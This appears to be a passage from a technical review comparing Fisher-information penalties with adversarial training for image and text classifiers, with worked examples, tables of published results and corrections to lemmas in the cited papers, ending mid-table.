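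*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a matching result for distances. The length of random noise that a linear classifier tolerates exceeds the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d. This is because only about 1/√d of a random vector's length lies along the weight vector w, and the rest has no effect on the output. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and noise must be about 24 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change 1% of a linear classifier's answers. The factor is √d for lengths and d for the KL divergence because the divergence grows with the square of the length.

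Random directions rarely find the worst one, as Zhang and colleagues showed in a numerical test. They built matrices of rank ten in 10,000 dimensions and estimated the largest eigenvalue as the largest value among 1,000 random directions. The estimate was off by 99.83%. The error fell to 13.91% when they searched an equivalent ten-by-ten matrix instead.

For a step of length ε, ½ε² times the trace is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Pensia and colleagues give it in a lemma as the exact value, whatever the direction of the step, and conclude that their penalty has the same objective as adversarial training. In the logistic example, a step of 0.1 along (4, 3) leaves w·x unchanged, so the divergence is exactly zero, while the lemma gives 0.0112. Two networks can also have the same trace and different worst cases. If one has nine eigenvalues of 1 and the other has a single nonzero eigenvalue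 of 9, the worst perturbation has a ninth as much effect on the first as on the second.

### Wide feature layers

The limit of K − 1 applies to the output. For features T = Ax + ε with unit Gaussian noise, F is AᵀA, and its rank can be as high as the number of features. With 512 features and 3,072 inputs, the trace can be up to 512 times the largest eigenvalue. If the encoder also learns its variances, the rank can reach twice the number of features.

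Training can then lower the trace substantially without reducing the worst case. If one eigenvalue is 4 and the other 511 are 0.1 each, the trace is 55.1, and halving the small eigenvalues cuts it by 46% but leaves λ_max at 4. Random noise, however, becomes a better substitute for an attack as the number of sensitive directions grows. With 512 equal eigenvalues, noise has a sixth of the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length, compared with 1/341 at best for a ten-class output. If r = tr F / λ_max, the trace penalty overestimates the worst case by a factor of r, and noise underestimates it by a factor of d/r.

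### Finding the worst direction

The worst direction is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. Computing it exactly takes on the order of d³ operations if one treats F as a general d × d matrix, as *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) notes. Virtual adversarial training avoids this with power iteration, which multiplies a vector by F repeatedly until the component along the top eigenvector dominates. For each image:

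1. Draw a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) with respect to r at r = ξv, for a very small ξ. This gradient is approximately ξFv.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1, use it as the new v, and repeat step 2 if necessary.
4. Add the divergence at the perturbation εv to the training loss.

The method computes the divergence without labels, so it also works on unlabelled images. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that one round of power iteration was enough for high performance on several benchmarks. The low rank of F probably explains why one round was enough. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, a random direction has on average 0.04% of the worst-case effect. If that direction has equal components along the two eigenvectors, multiplying it by F once raises its effect to 96% of the worst case.

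TRADES maximises the same divergence with PGD. For a small ℓ2 budget, its objective is therefore approximately

E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + ½βε²λ_max(F(x)) ].

A Fisher penalty on the output replaces λ_max(F) with tr F. In this limit, the two objectives differ only by a factor that varies from image to image and lies between 1 and K − 1.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the eigenvector to attack the network. Their one-step spectral attack computes Fv without storing F, by averaging (g·v)g, where g is the loss gradient for a class drawn from the network's predictions. After the iteration converges, the attack flips the perturbation's sign if the loss has not risen. The attack took 0.28 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.49 seconds with a full eigendecomposition. On ImageNet, the full decomposition was intractable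 and power iteration took 48 seconds. Drawing about 200 class samples, instead of summing over all 1,000 classes, cut this to about three seconds. Zhao et al. also trained a separate classifier to detect attacked images from the eigenvalues of F.

### The largest eigenvalue as a measure of robustness

In their 2026 work, Zhang and colleagues propose the average of λ_max(F(x)) over a dataset as a measure of robustness that does not require an attack. They also bound it by

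λ_max(F) ≤ 2 max_k p_k(1 − p_k) · ‖J‖₂²,

where ‖J‖₂ is the largest singular value of the logit Jacobian. The main text of their paper omits the factor of 2, but their appendix includes it, and the bound needs it. With two equally likely classes, p_k(1 − p_k) is 0.25, while the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is 0.5.

The product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on ‖J‖₂. Zhang and colleagues use such products to derive a theoretical ranking of four architectures, from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They then trained these networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 and tested them. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack in the table searches for a small ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error.

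| Network | Average λ_max | CW attack success | PGD attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 has the lowest sensitivity and resists both attacks best, which contradicts the theoretical ranking. Products of layer norms are only upper bounds, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that trained weights can change the order. The measured eigenvalues match the attack results better, but the transformer has a lower average eigenvalue than ResNet18 even though both attacks succeed against it more often. Four networks are too few to establish a correlation.

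Training a ResNet18 against the CW attack also lowered the measure, from 2.38 to 0.82. The CW attack's success rate dropped from 93.64% to 29.60%, but PGD still succeeded on 86.67% of the images. One likely reason is that the PGD attack used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. Such a perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 12, far too large for a local ℓ2 measure to describe. Computing the measure for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 took about three times as long as running PGD, so it is useful for explaining a network's sensitivity rather than for saving time.

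### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The KL divergence has no first-order term, but the loss for a fixed label does. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ℓ(x + δ) is approximately ℓ(x) + g·δ. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value of g·δ within the budget is ε‖g‖\*. Min-max training therefore approximately minimises

E[ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖\* ].

*Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) proves this for one-step attacks, with an error of order ε². An ℓ2 budget gives a penalty on the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and an ℓ∞ budget gives one on its ℓ1 norm. For the linear classifier with w = (3, −4) and a margin of 2.2, the clean loss is 0.105 and the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 0.50. With a budget of 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.155, against an exact value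 of 0.168. With a budget of 0.3, it seriously underestimates the loss, giving 0.255 against an exact value of 0.403.

The trace of F is the average of ‖g‖₂² over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The gradient penalty ε‖g‖₂, averaged over the same labels, is at most ε√(tr F), because an average length is at most the root of the average squared length. For any one label, however, the gradient Jᵀ(p − e) depends on the logit Jacobian J only through the direction p − e, while F covers all the directions in which the probabilities can change.

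If adversarial training acts like a gradient penalty, it should reduce gradients even though its objective has no gradient term. Finlay and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. The distances and errors below are for an ℓ2 PGD attack.

| Training | Largest gradient norm on test images | Median distance to an error | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.21 | 0.09 | 53.98% |
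| One-step ℓ∞ attack | 35.77 | 0.18 | 24.63% |
| One-step ℓ2 attack | 32.13 | 0.30 | 13.54% |
| One-step ℓ2 attack, gradient cap and bounded logits | 9.22 | 0.56 | 12.12% |

The "gradient cap" in the last row penalizes the largest gradient norm in each training batch, which adds a worst case over examples to the worst case over perturbations. It reduced the largest gradient by more than two thirds but barely changed the error at 0.1. The largest gradient comes from one extreme image, so it is a poor measure of how many ordinary images an attack can change.

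### Noise as Tikhonov regularisation

Under random noise the first-order term g·δ averages to zero, leaving only second-order effects, so the average increase in the loss is proportional to the square of the noise level. The worst-case increase is proportional to the length of the perturbation. Bishop (1995) worked out the average effect in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Tikhonov regularisation penalises the squared derivatives of a function.

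For squared error with noise of variance η², the expansion gives two extra terms. The first is ½η²‖J‖²_F, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs. The second multiplies the network's curvature by its residual, the difference between output and label, and can be negative. Bishop showed that, to the order of the approximation, the second term vanishes at the minimum because the output there is close to the average label for each input and the residuals cancel. His argument requires a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach that average. For a linear model the curvature is zero, so training with noise is exactly ridge regression.

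For cross-entropy with sigmoid outputs yₖ, the remaining penalty is

½η² Σₖ ‖∇ₓyₖ‖² / (yₖ(1 − yₖ)).

Each term has the same form as the Fisher information of the logistic feature. The sum is the trace of F for independent binary outputs, so Bishop's result is the same average-case formula, ½σ² tr F, derived from the loss instead of the KL divergence. Pensia and colleagues obtain the same expression from mutual information. Adding Gaussian noise of variance δ to the input lowers the mutual information between the features and the input by about ½δΦ(T|X).

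The clean labels are essential here. In *Noise & Pattern*, Bauer and Müller (2025) train an autoencoder to find defects in product images, and they add the same noise to the input and the target. The penalty then becomes σ²‖J − I‖²_F, where I is the identity matrix, which encourages the network to pass small changes through instead of suppressing them. They also show that the leftover curvature term vanishes in a ReLU network when the input lies inside a region where the network is linear.

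### Operator norms

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann connect adversarial training to the Jacobian without the softmax probabilities that enter F. In Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, the attack maximises the ℓq length of the change in the logits under an ℓp budget. For a small budget, the maximum is ε times the operator norm

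‖J‖_{p,q} = maximum over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖Jv‖_q.

To first order, the worst-case change in a network's output is the size of the input perturbation times the operator norm of the Jacobian J. When the input and output are both measured in the ℓ2 norm, this operator norm is the largest singular value of J. For a single linear output, it is the dual norm of the weights. The first-order result is exact for a ReLU network as long as the perturbation stays within one linear region.

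In their proof, Roth and colleagues treat PGD as a form of power iteration. The forward pass multiplies the perturbation by J, and the backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ. When the step size is very large, each update discards the previous perturbation and PGD becomes the ordinary power method. They also report that, in their experiments, adversarial perturbations line up with the leading singular vectors and adversarial training shrinks the singular values.

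An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. Penalising the product of the weight matrices' norms constrains the classifier everywhere, so it would discourage those sharp changes even though no realistic image lies there. This is an argument for penalising the norm only at the training images, although doing so takes as much computation as PGD training.

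The largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most ½, so λ_max(F) is at most ½‖J‖₂². If J has a small operator norm, the largest eigenvalue of F must therefore also be small. The converse does not hold, because F can be small even when J has a large norm if the network's predictions are very confident.

### A two-class example

Linear classifiers allow an exact comparison without the small-perturbation approximation. Take the two classes from the previous section, with centres at μ = (1, 1) and −μ and a covariance matrix Σ with variances 2 and 0.2. A classifier that uses the sign of w·x has robust accuracy

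Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) / √(wᵀΣw) )

under an ℓ2 budget of ε, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero shows that μ − εw/‖w‖₂ must be a multiple of Σw. If ε is less than the length of μ, which is 1.41, this multiple is positive and the solution has the form

w ∝ (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, with κ = ε wᵀΣw / ( ‖w‖₂ (w·μ − ε‖w‖₂) ).

Min-max training with the logistic loss gives the same direction for w, because once the length of w is optimized, the expected loss depends only on the ratio inside Φ.

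The Fisher-penalised feature is T = w·x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and its penalty is ‖w‖₂². How well T predicts the label depends only on w·μ / √(wᵀΣw + 1). Suppose that the penalty holds the length of w at c. The 1 under the root then equals ‖w‖₂²/c², and the ratio becomes

w·μ / √( wᵀ(Σ + I/c²)w ).

The objective is largest at w ∝ (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ, with κ = 1/c². The min-max and Fisher-penalised classifiers therefore belong to the same one-parameter family, in which κ adds equal variance to every input direction.

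| κ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, ε = 1 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 58.0% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 67.3% | 83.4% |
| 1.65 | 96.3% | 67.6% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 67.0% | 78.3% |
| Very large | 91.1% | 65.4% | 75.0% |

For an ℓ2 budget of 1, min-max training selects κ ≈ 1.65. A Fisher penalty that keeps the length of w at 0.78 selects the same classifier. Most of the gain in robust accuracy is reached by κ = 1, which adds nine points and lowers clean accuracy by less than two.

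The objectives still differ in how they set κ. In min-max training, the budget ε determines κ, which is about 0.19 at ε = 0.5 and grows without limit as ε approaches 1.41. The Fisher weight β is not tied to a budget, so a practitioner would have to tune it by measuring robust accuracy.

### Why an ℓ∞ budget breaks the match

The last column of the table falls steadily as κ rises. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ instead of ε‖w‖₂. When the inputs are uncorrelated within each class, the best weight for an input with positive mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² is proportional to (μᵢ − ε)/σᵢ², or zero if μᵢ is below ε. Min-max training subtracts the budget from each mean and discards inputs that an attacker could cancel completely. A Fisher penalty shrinks weights but does not remove such inputs. Both means here are 1, so subtracting 0.5 from each leaves the direction of w unchanged,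 and the unpenalised classifier remains the best one. The penalty therefore lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

For general networks, random noise that moves every input value by exactly +ε or −ε stays within the ℓ∞ budget and changes the output by ½ε² tr F on average. This average, which is an upper bound for an ℓ2 attack, is therefore a lower bound for an ℓ∞ attack, because the worst case within a budget must be at least as large as the average. The ℓ∞ worst case can be up to d times this bound.

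The two linear classifiers from the discussion of norms show that the trace can be misleading about ℓ∞ robustness. One has a single weight of 10, and the other has 3,072 weights of 0.01. Their squared ℓ2 norms are 100 and 0.31, so at equal confidence the Fisher penalty is about 326 times smaller for the second. Their squared ℓ1 norms, which determine the ℓ∞ worst case, are 100 and 944, so the second is more than nine times as sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack by this squared measure. Most published comparisons on CIFAR-10 use the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the close match between the two objectives for ℓ2 gives little reason to expect a Fisher penalty to do well in them.

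### Does adversarial training lower Fisher information?

Terzi and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces the Fisher information of the features. Keeping the worst-case KL divergence between feature distributions small requires keeping ½ε²λ_max small, where λ_max is now the largest eigenvalue of the features' Fisher information matrix F. But standard adversarial training restricts the output, not the features. The features can remain sensitive in directions that the last layer ignores, so the argument does not show that their Fisher information must fall.

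Terzi and colleagues found that a larger training budget lowered the information in the weights of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Through the link described in the previous section, this tends to lower the Fisher information in the features too. They take the result as evidence that a network can become robust without becoming less sensitive in the ordinary sense of having a smaller feature Jacobian. The direct evidence of reduced sensitivity concerns outputs. Zhang and colleagues measured eigenvalues, Finlay and colleagues measured loss gradients, and Roth and colleagues measured singular values, all of which fell after adversarial training.

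Researchers can reconstruct an input image from adversarially trained features, which seems hard to reconcile with a loss of information. Terzi and colleagues argue that the details are still in the features but that noise in the weights prevents the classifier from accessing them. The features also remain useful for other tasks. With a new linear classifier, features from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 58.34% accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, compared with 36.6% for standard features. On a closer pair of tasks, from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, standard features did better, with 80.18% against 74.47%. Fisher information measures the response to small changes, so it can fall while the features keep enough of the image's broad structure for a new classifier to use.

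## What does a Fisher penalty guarantee, and what can it miss?

Pensia and colleagues prove that if a network's features carry little Fisher information about the input, small perturbations can change the prediction on only a limited share of inputs. The proof does not rely on an attack, whereas the guarantee from adversarial training depends on finding the exact inner maximum. But the Fisher guarantee holds only for perturbations small enough for the quadratic approximation to be accurate. A network can also lower its Fisher information by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundary.

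### From features to predictions

Suppose later layers compute a prediction Ŷ from the features T without access to the input itself. By Lemma 5 of Pensia and colleagues,

Φ(Ŷ|X) ≤ Φ(T|X).

This holds because the score of a given prediction is an average of the scores of all the feature vectors that lead to it. Those scores can partly cancel when averaged, so their mean squared length cannot rise. For example, let T be a single input x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and let Ŷ be the sign of T. The Fisher information of T is 1 at every x, while that of Ŷ is 0.64 at x = 0 and 0.13 at x = 2, where almost every draw of T is positive.

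This limit also applies to any classifier on top of the encoder, but only if the classifier uses a single draw of the features. Fisher information adds up over independent draws, so for the 12 draws that Pensia and colleagues average, the limit is 12Φ(T|X). With unlimited draws, the classifier's answer becomes a fixed function of the input and the limit becomes infinite, so they need another argument for that case.

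### From KL divergence to stable predictions

The second argument treats the classifier as a vote. A function g assigns a class to each feature vector T, and f(x) is the class g assigns most often when the encoder draws T many times for the input x. The margin m(x) is the winner's vote share minus the runner-up's, so a vote of 65% to 35% has a margin of 0.3. Φ(x) is short for Φ(T|X=x), and the argument considers any perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε.

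1. The KL divergence between the feature distributions at the clean and perturbed inputs is at most about ½ε²Φ(x).
2. The divergence between the two vote distributions is no larger, because g computes the votes from the features.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of classes changes by at most the square root of half this divergence.
4. The margin changes by at most twice that amount, or ε√Φ(x).
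5. If m(x) is larger than ε√Φ(x), the same class wins at every allowed perturbation.

If Φ(x) = 4 and ε = 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.02, so each vote share moves by at most 0.1 and the margin by at most 0.2. A 65–35 vote has a margin of 0.3, so it would keep its winner.

Step 1 comes from Lemma 7, in which Pensia and colleagues mistakenly give the upper bound as an exact value. In the last line of the proof, they set uᵀF(x)u equal to the trace Φ(x) for a step in the direction u, but the inequality they cite shows only that uᵀF(x)u ≤ Φ(x). The five steps need only an upper bound, so the mistake does not affect them.

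Lemma 8 turns this condition on one input into a statement about the whole distribution. Choose a threshold η between 0 and 1. By Markov's inequality, ε²Φ(x) can exceed η on at most a share ε²Φ(T|X)/η of the inputs. Hence

P(f is constant within ε of x) ≥ P(m(x) > √η) − (ε²Φ(T|X) + o(ε²))/η.

The left side is the share of inputs whose prediction no perturbation within ε can change. The first term on the right is the share of inputs with a large margin. The o(ε²) term is the error of the quadratic approximation. This error shrinks faster than ε², and Pensia and colleagues assume it does so uniformly over all inputs.

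Suppose Φ(T|X) = 4, ε = 0.1 and 95% of inputs have a margin above 0.5. Then η is 0.25, the subtracted term is 0.16 and, ignoring the error term, at least 79% of inputs are stable. A higher η makes the subtracted term smaller, but fewer inputs have the required margin. Stable predictions can be wrong, so the bound guarantees only that robust accuracy is at least the stable share minus the clean error rate.

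No margin can exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if ε²Φ(T|X) is below 1. This is a demanding condition at standard budgets:

| Budget | Longest ℓ2 perturbation | Φ(T\|X) must be below |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.13 |

Randomised smoothing shows how much of this comes from the method of proof. If the features are the input plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is exactly ε²/(2σ²). For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25 and a winning share of 90%, the exact calculation certifies a radius of 0.32, while steps 2 to 5 with the exact divergence certify 0.20. If the trace replaces the exact divergence, as in Lemma 8, the same steps certify only 0.0036, because the trace is 3,072 times the largest eigenvalue.

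### Is the penalty the same as adversarial training?

Pensia and colleagues remark that making Φ(x) small on average is "identical to the objective of adversarial training" as Mądry and colleagues define it. A logistic classifier with two inputs is enough to test this claim. If its weight vector has length 5 and a correctly classified point has a logit of 2, the point lies 0.4 from the decision boundary. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 5 changes no decision.

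| Quantity | Original | All logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clean loss | 0.127 | 0.00005 |
| Fisher information at the point | 2.62 | 0.028 |
| Worst-case loss, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 0.97 | 2.58 |

The Fisher information falls about 92-fold while the worst-case loss more than doubles, so the two objectives rank these classifiers in opposite orders. They can also disagree in the other direction if an encoder has a very sensitive feature that the last layer doesn't use. That feature makes the Fisher penalty on the features large but doesn't affect the min-max loss.

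TRADES is closer to a Fisher penalty, because it penalises the largest eigenvalue of F when the ℓ2 budget is small. At a budget of 0.5, however, scaling up the logits in this example raises the worst-case KL divergence from 0.55 to 2.58, while the quadratic approximation falls from 0.33 to 0.0035.

### How far the local approximation reaches

F is the Hessian of the KL divergence at zero perturbation, as Zhao and colleagues note in their paper on the spectral attack. It therefore measures curvature at that point, but not how far away the quadratic approximation stays accurate. For a Gaussian encoder with a fixed σ, the exact divergence is the squared distance between the two mean feature vectors divided by 2σ², so the approximation's accuracy depends only on how well the Jacobian predicts how far the features move.

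Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured this range on 1,000 ImageNet images and seven trained encoders. They moved each image in a fixed direction and recorded the distance at which the change in its features first differed from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10%, in either squared length or direction. They measured distance in grey levels. One grey level is a root-mean-square change of one brightness step out of 255, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.52 at this image size.

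In random directions, the median departure occurred at 0.05 grey levels for CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and at 0.31 for DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. For the three encoders trained on labels, it occurred between 0.12 and 0.16. For six of the seven encoders, the median was smaller than the error from rounding an image to whole grey levels. The usual ImageNet attack budget of 4/255 allows changes of up to four grey levels.

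Past the departure point, the prediction's error depends on the direction. In random directions, the features at first moved further than predicted, and the median squared distance peaked at 1.3 to 8 times the prediction. In the most sensitive direction, they moved much less than predicted, and at about one grey level the squared distance was at most 3.2% of the prediction. In four encoders, the median departure point in this direction was at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest scale in the study.

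Despite these results, the trace bound could still hold at ordinary budgets because it is so loose. The trace is d times the average squared response to a random direction, where d is the number of input values. But the bound's derivation does not apply at those budgets, and an attack can search directions that the study did not cover.

Reducing the Jacobian may also help less than predicted. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5. The departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels. At the largest budget, the predicted squared response to random directions was about 1,700 times smaller than without adversarial training. However, the actual response peaked at 658 times the prediction, compared with 2.6 times for the standard network. Combining these medians gives a roughly sevenfold reduction in the peak squared response,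 though the two peaks occur at different distances. The study did not include encoders trained with a Fisher penalty.

### A low average can hide fragile inputs

The penalty controls the average of Φ(x), but Φ(x) can be far above that average on a few inputs. If Φ(x) is 0.1 on 99% of inputs and 400 on the rest, the average is about 4.1. At ε = 0.1, the margin can change by at most 0.03 on the first group, but the limit for the second group is 2, which is larger than any margin. Lemma 8 allows for such inputs by subtracting a share of the data, but it does not identify them.

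Adversarial training also averages over images, and Markov's inequality again bounds the share of images that can fail. This bound has no approximation error and accounts for the correct label, but it requires solving the inner maximization exactly. Lemma 8 avoids that step but leaves an error term of unknown size.

### Lowering Fisher information through confidence

For a logistic feature, the penalty ‖w‖²p(1 − p) can be made small by confident predictions as well as by small weights. As all the logits grow by a common factor, Φ(x) rises until the logit reaches about 2.4, which corresponds to a confidence of 92%, and then falls towards zero.

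The average depends on how much data lies close to the boundary. Suppose the classifier's weights grow from length 5 to length 25 while its boundary stays fixed:

| Distance of the data from the boundary | Average Φ, ‖w‖ = 5 | Average Φ, ‖w‖ = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.4 | 2.62 | 0.028 |
| Evenly spread from 0.4 to 1 on each side | 0.94 | 0.0019 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 on each side | 2.47 | 12.5 |

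In the last row, the average rises fivefold. Confident points contribute almost nothing, but each point within about 1/‖w‖ of the boundary contributes on the order of ‖w‖². The number of these nearby points shrinks in proportion to 1/‖w‖, so the average grows in proportion to ‖w‖ times the density of data at the boundary. Even a small amount of data there eventually raises the average. If 1% of the points in the second row are instead spread evenly within 0.4 of the boundary, the average falls from 0.98 to 0.31 at ‖w‖ = 25, then rises to 1.25 at ‖w‖ = 100.

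A finite training set weakens this protection. If no training point lies exactly on the decision boundary, sufficiently large weights make the model confident on all of them, and the training penalty goes to zero, while the average penalty over the full distribution can keep growing. Training may have to pass through weights with a higher penalty before it reaches such large weights, and weight decay would discourage their growth.

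A Gaussian encoder cannot lower the penalty just by rescaling its features, but it can do so by making the feature means almost flat around each training image and changing them sharply between images. This is a good solution if the flat regions extend beyond the perturbation budget. However, the penalty measures only the slope at each image, so it is the same whether the flat region is wide or narrow.

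In their paper on Fisher information as a robustness measure, Zhang and colleagues interpret high confidence as "a stable and robust region". The rescaled logistic classifier is a counterexample, because rescaling raises confidence without changing the distance to the boundary. They also propose a score that averages 1/λ_max(F) over a dataset, where higher means more robust. A single very confident input can dominate this score. If λ_max is 2 on 99 inputs and 0.00001 on one, the average is about 1,000, but without that one input it would be 0.5.

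### Gradient masking

A network that lowers its Fisher information by becoming more confident also shrinks the loss gradients that most attacks follow. In the logistic example, multiplying the logits by 5 shrinks the gradient for the correct label by a factor of about 525. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient, so it keeps working until the gradient's entries round to zero, as they did in the defended network that Croce and Hein examined.

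*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), an early paper, treated this effect as a strength. It used Fisher information to argue that the input to a saturated network can change a lot with little change in the output, and that this probably protects against gradient-based attacks. Saturation may well stop those attacks, but harmful perturbations can still exist close to the original input.

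*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* isolates the effect of confidence by rescaling only the logits of a language model trained to classify film reviews. This raises the model's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any prediction. Four attacks then try to change the predicted label by altering words or letters. In the last column, the attacks use rescaled logits, as in the test of DDi, with a scaling factor fitted on validation data.

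| Attack | Original model | Overconfident copy | Overconfident copy, recalibrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

Accuracy under three of the attacks roughly triples, but recalibration removes nearly all of the gain. Very low confidence can also disrupt attacks. When the model's confidence was just above 50%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose to 32.18%, but a scaling factor tuned directly against the attack brought it back to 21.98%.

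*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) finds similar false robustness in a form of adversarial training that weights examples by their distance from the boundary. The method looked robust under ordinary PGD, but rescaling the logits by a factor of 10 during the attack noticeably lowered its robust accuracy.

Evaluators can therefore test a Fisher-penalised network by rescaling its logits, or by using attacks that do not depend on their scale. Attacks based on F can avoid the problem by using only its top eigenvector, not the eigenvalue. In the logistic example, this eigenvector points along w at any scale. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* generates training examples this way, taking a full-budget step along the signs of the eigenvector's entries. However, an eigenvector's overall sign is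 arbitrary, and the published algorithm does not check which of the two opposite steps raises the loss.

### A penalty with the opposite effect

Shen set out to penalise the largest eigenvalue of F but arrived at a penalty with a different effect. The derivation writes F as JᵀGJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the output probabilities and G is the Fisher matrix with respect to those probabilities. It then drops J and replaces the largest eigenvalue of G with its trace, which gives

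Σᵢ 1/pᵢ.

This term contains no derivative with respect to the input. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the training images have the same penalty, however differently they behave on nearby images.

Dropping J also reverses the preference between confident and uncertain predictions. For two classes, Σ 1/pᵢ equals 1/(p(1 − p)), the reciprocal of the factor in the logistic Fisher information:

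| Probability of one class | Factor in the Fisher information, p(1 − p) | Shen's penalty, 1/(p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 101 |

Shen argues that overconfident predictions are sensitive to attack because the penalty becomes infinite for them. In the logistic model, however, J contributes a factor of p²(1 − p)², which more than cancels the growth of G, so the Fisher information goes to zero.

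The penalty works much like label smoothing, as Shen acknowledges. With ten classes, it is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of 10%. On MNIST, Shen added the penalty to ordinary cross-entropy with a weight of 0.02. At that weight, the total loss for an image is lowest when the correct class gets a probability of only about 31%. The network can still be accurate because the other nine classes get less than 8% each, and Shen reports clean accuracy of around 98.95% across a range of weights.

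With a penalty weight of 0.022, the one-step spectral attack fooled the MNIST network on fewer than 10% of images, even with perturbations of ℓ2 length 6. At a weight of 0.02, other one-step attacks of the same length fooled it on more than 60%, so the low rate reflects a weak attack more than a robust network. In tests with nine other attacks, the average perturbation needed to cause an error was 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as without the penalty. For PGD in ℓ∞, it rose from 0.073 to 0.110. By comparison, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was still 89.3% accurate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

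### The MNIST tests of the Fisher penalty

Pensia and colleagues tested their penalty on MNIST with two small networks. In the first, a single layer computes the means and variances of ten features, which serve directly as logits. The second has two hidden layers, of 100 and 20 units, before the features. They attacked both networks with one-step FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, using ten random starting points per image.

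Without the penalty, the single-layer network was 14.31% accurate under attack and the deeper one 2.6%. As β increased, the single-layer network became more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. The deeper network's accuracy under attack rose at first, then fell once the penalty began to damage the classifier. Pensia and colleagues plot accuracy relative to the unpenalised networks, which makes gains from these low starting points look large. A tenfold improvement on 2.6% would still leave about three quarters of the images misclassified.

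They also ran PGD on the deeper network. Absolute accuracy was lower but followed the same trend as β increased, so the gain is probably not just an artefact of the one-step attack. They did not compare the penalty with adversarial training, and they report no test with rescaled logits. They also acknowledge that stronger attacks defeated the classifier. The experiments support the modest claim that some Fisher regularisation helps small networks against weak attacks.

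### What noise-based penalties cover

A penalty that fails against attacks may still help with perturbations that nobody chooses to be harmful. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, compares the directions in which inputs will vary after deployment with the directions a penalty suppresses. Let Σ_task be the average of δδᵀ over perturbations δ that leave the label unchanged, such as sensor noise. The penalty is

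λ · E[tr(JᵀJΣ′)],

where J is the Jacobian of the features and Σ′ sets how strongly to penalise each direction. With Σ′ equal to the identity matrix, it is the contractive penalty, or the Fisher penalty for an encoder with fixed Gaussian noise. Small random noise in every pixel approximates the same thing.

Rajput studies a linear model whose weights change from v to (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v under the penalty, and measures its sensitivity by the drift, the average squared change in the output under the deployment perturbations. Rajput proves that the drift goes to zero as λ grows if Σ′ covers every direction in which the inputs will vary. Part of the drift can remain, however large λ becomes, if Σ′ gives no weight to one of these directions.

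Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and perturbations of variance 1 along the first input only. The initial drift is 0.36.

| Penalty, λ = 2 | Σ′ | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.36 |
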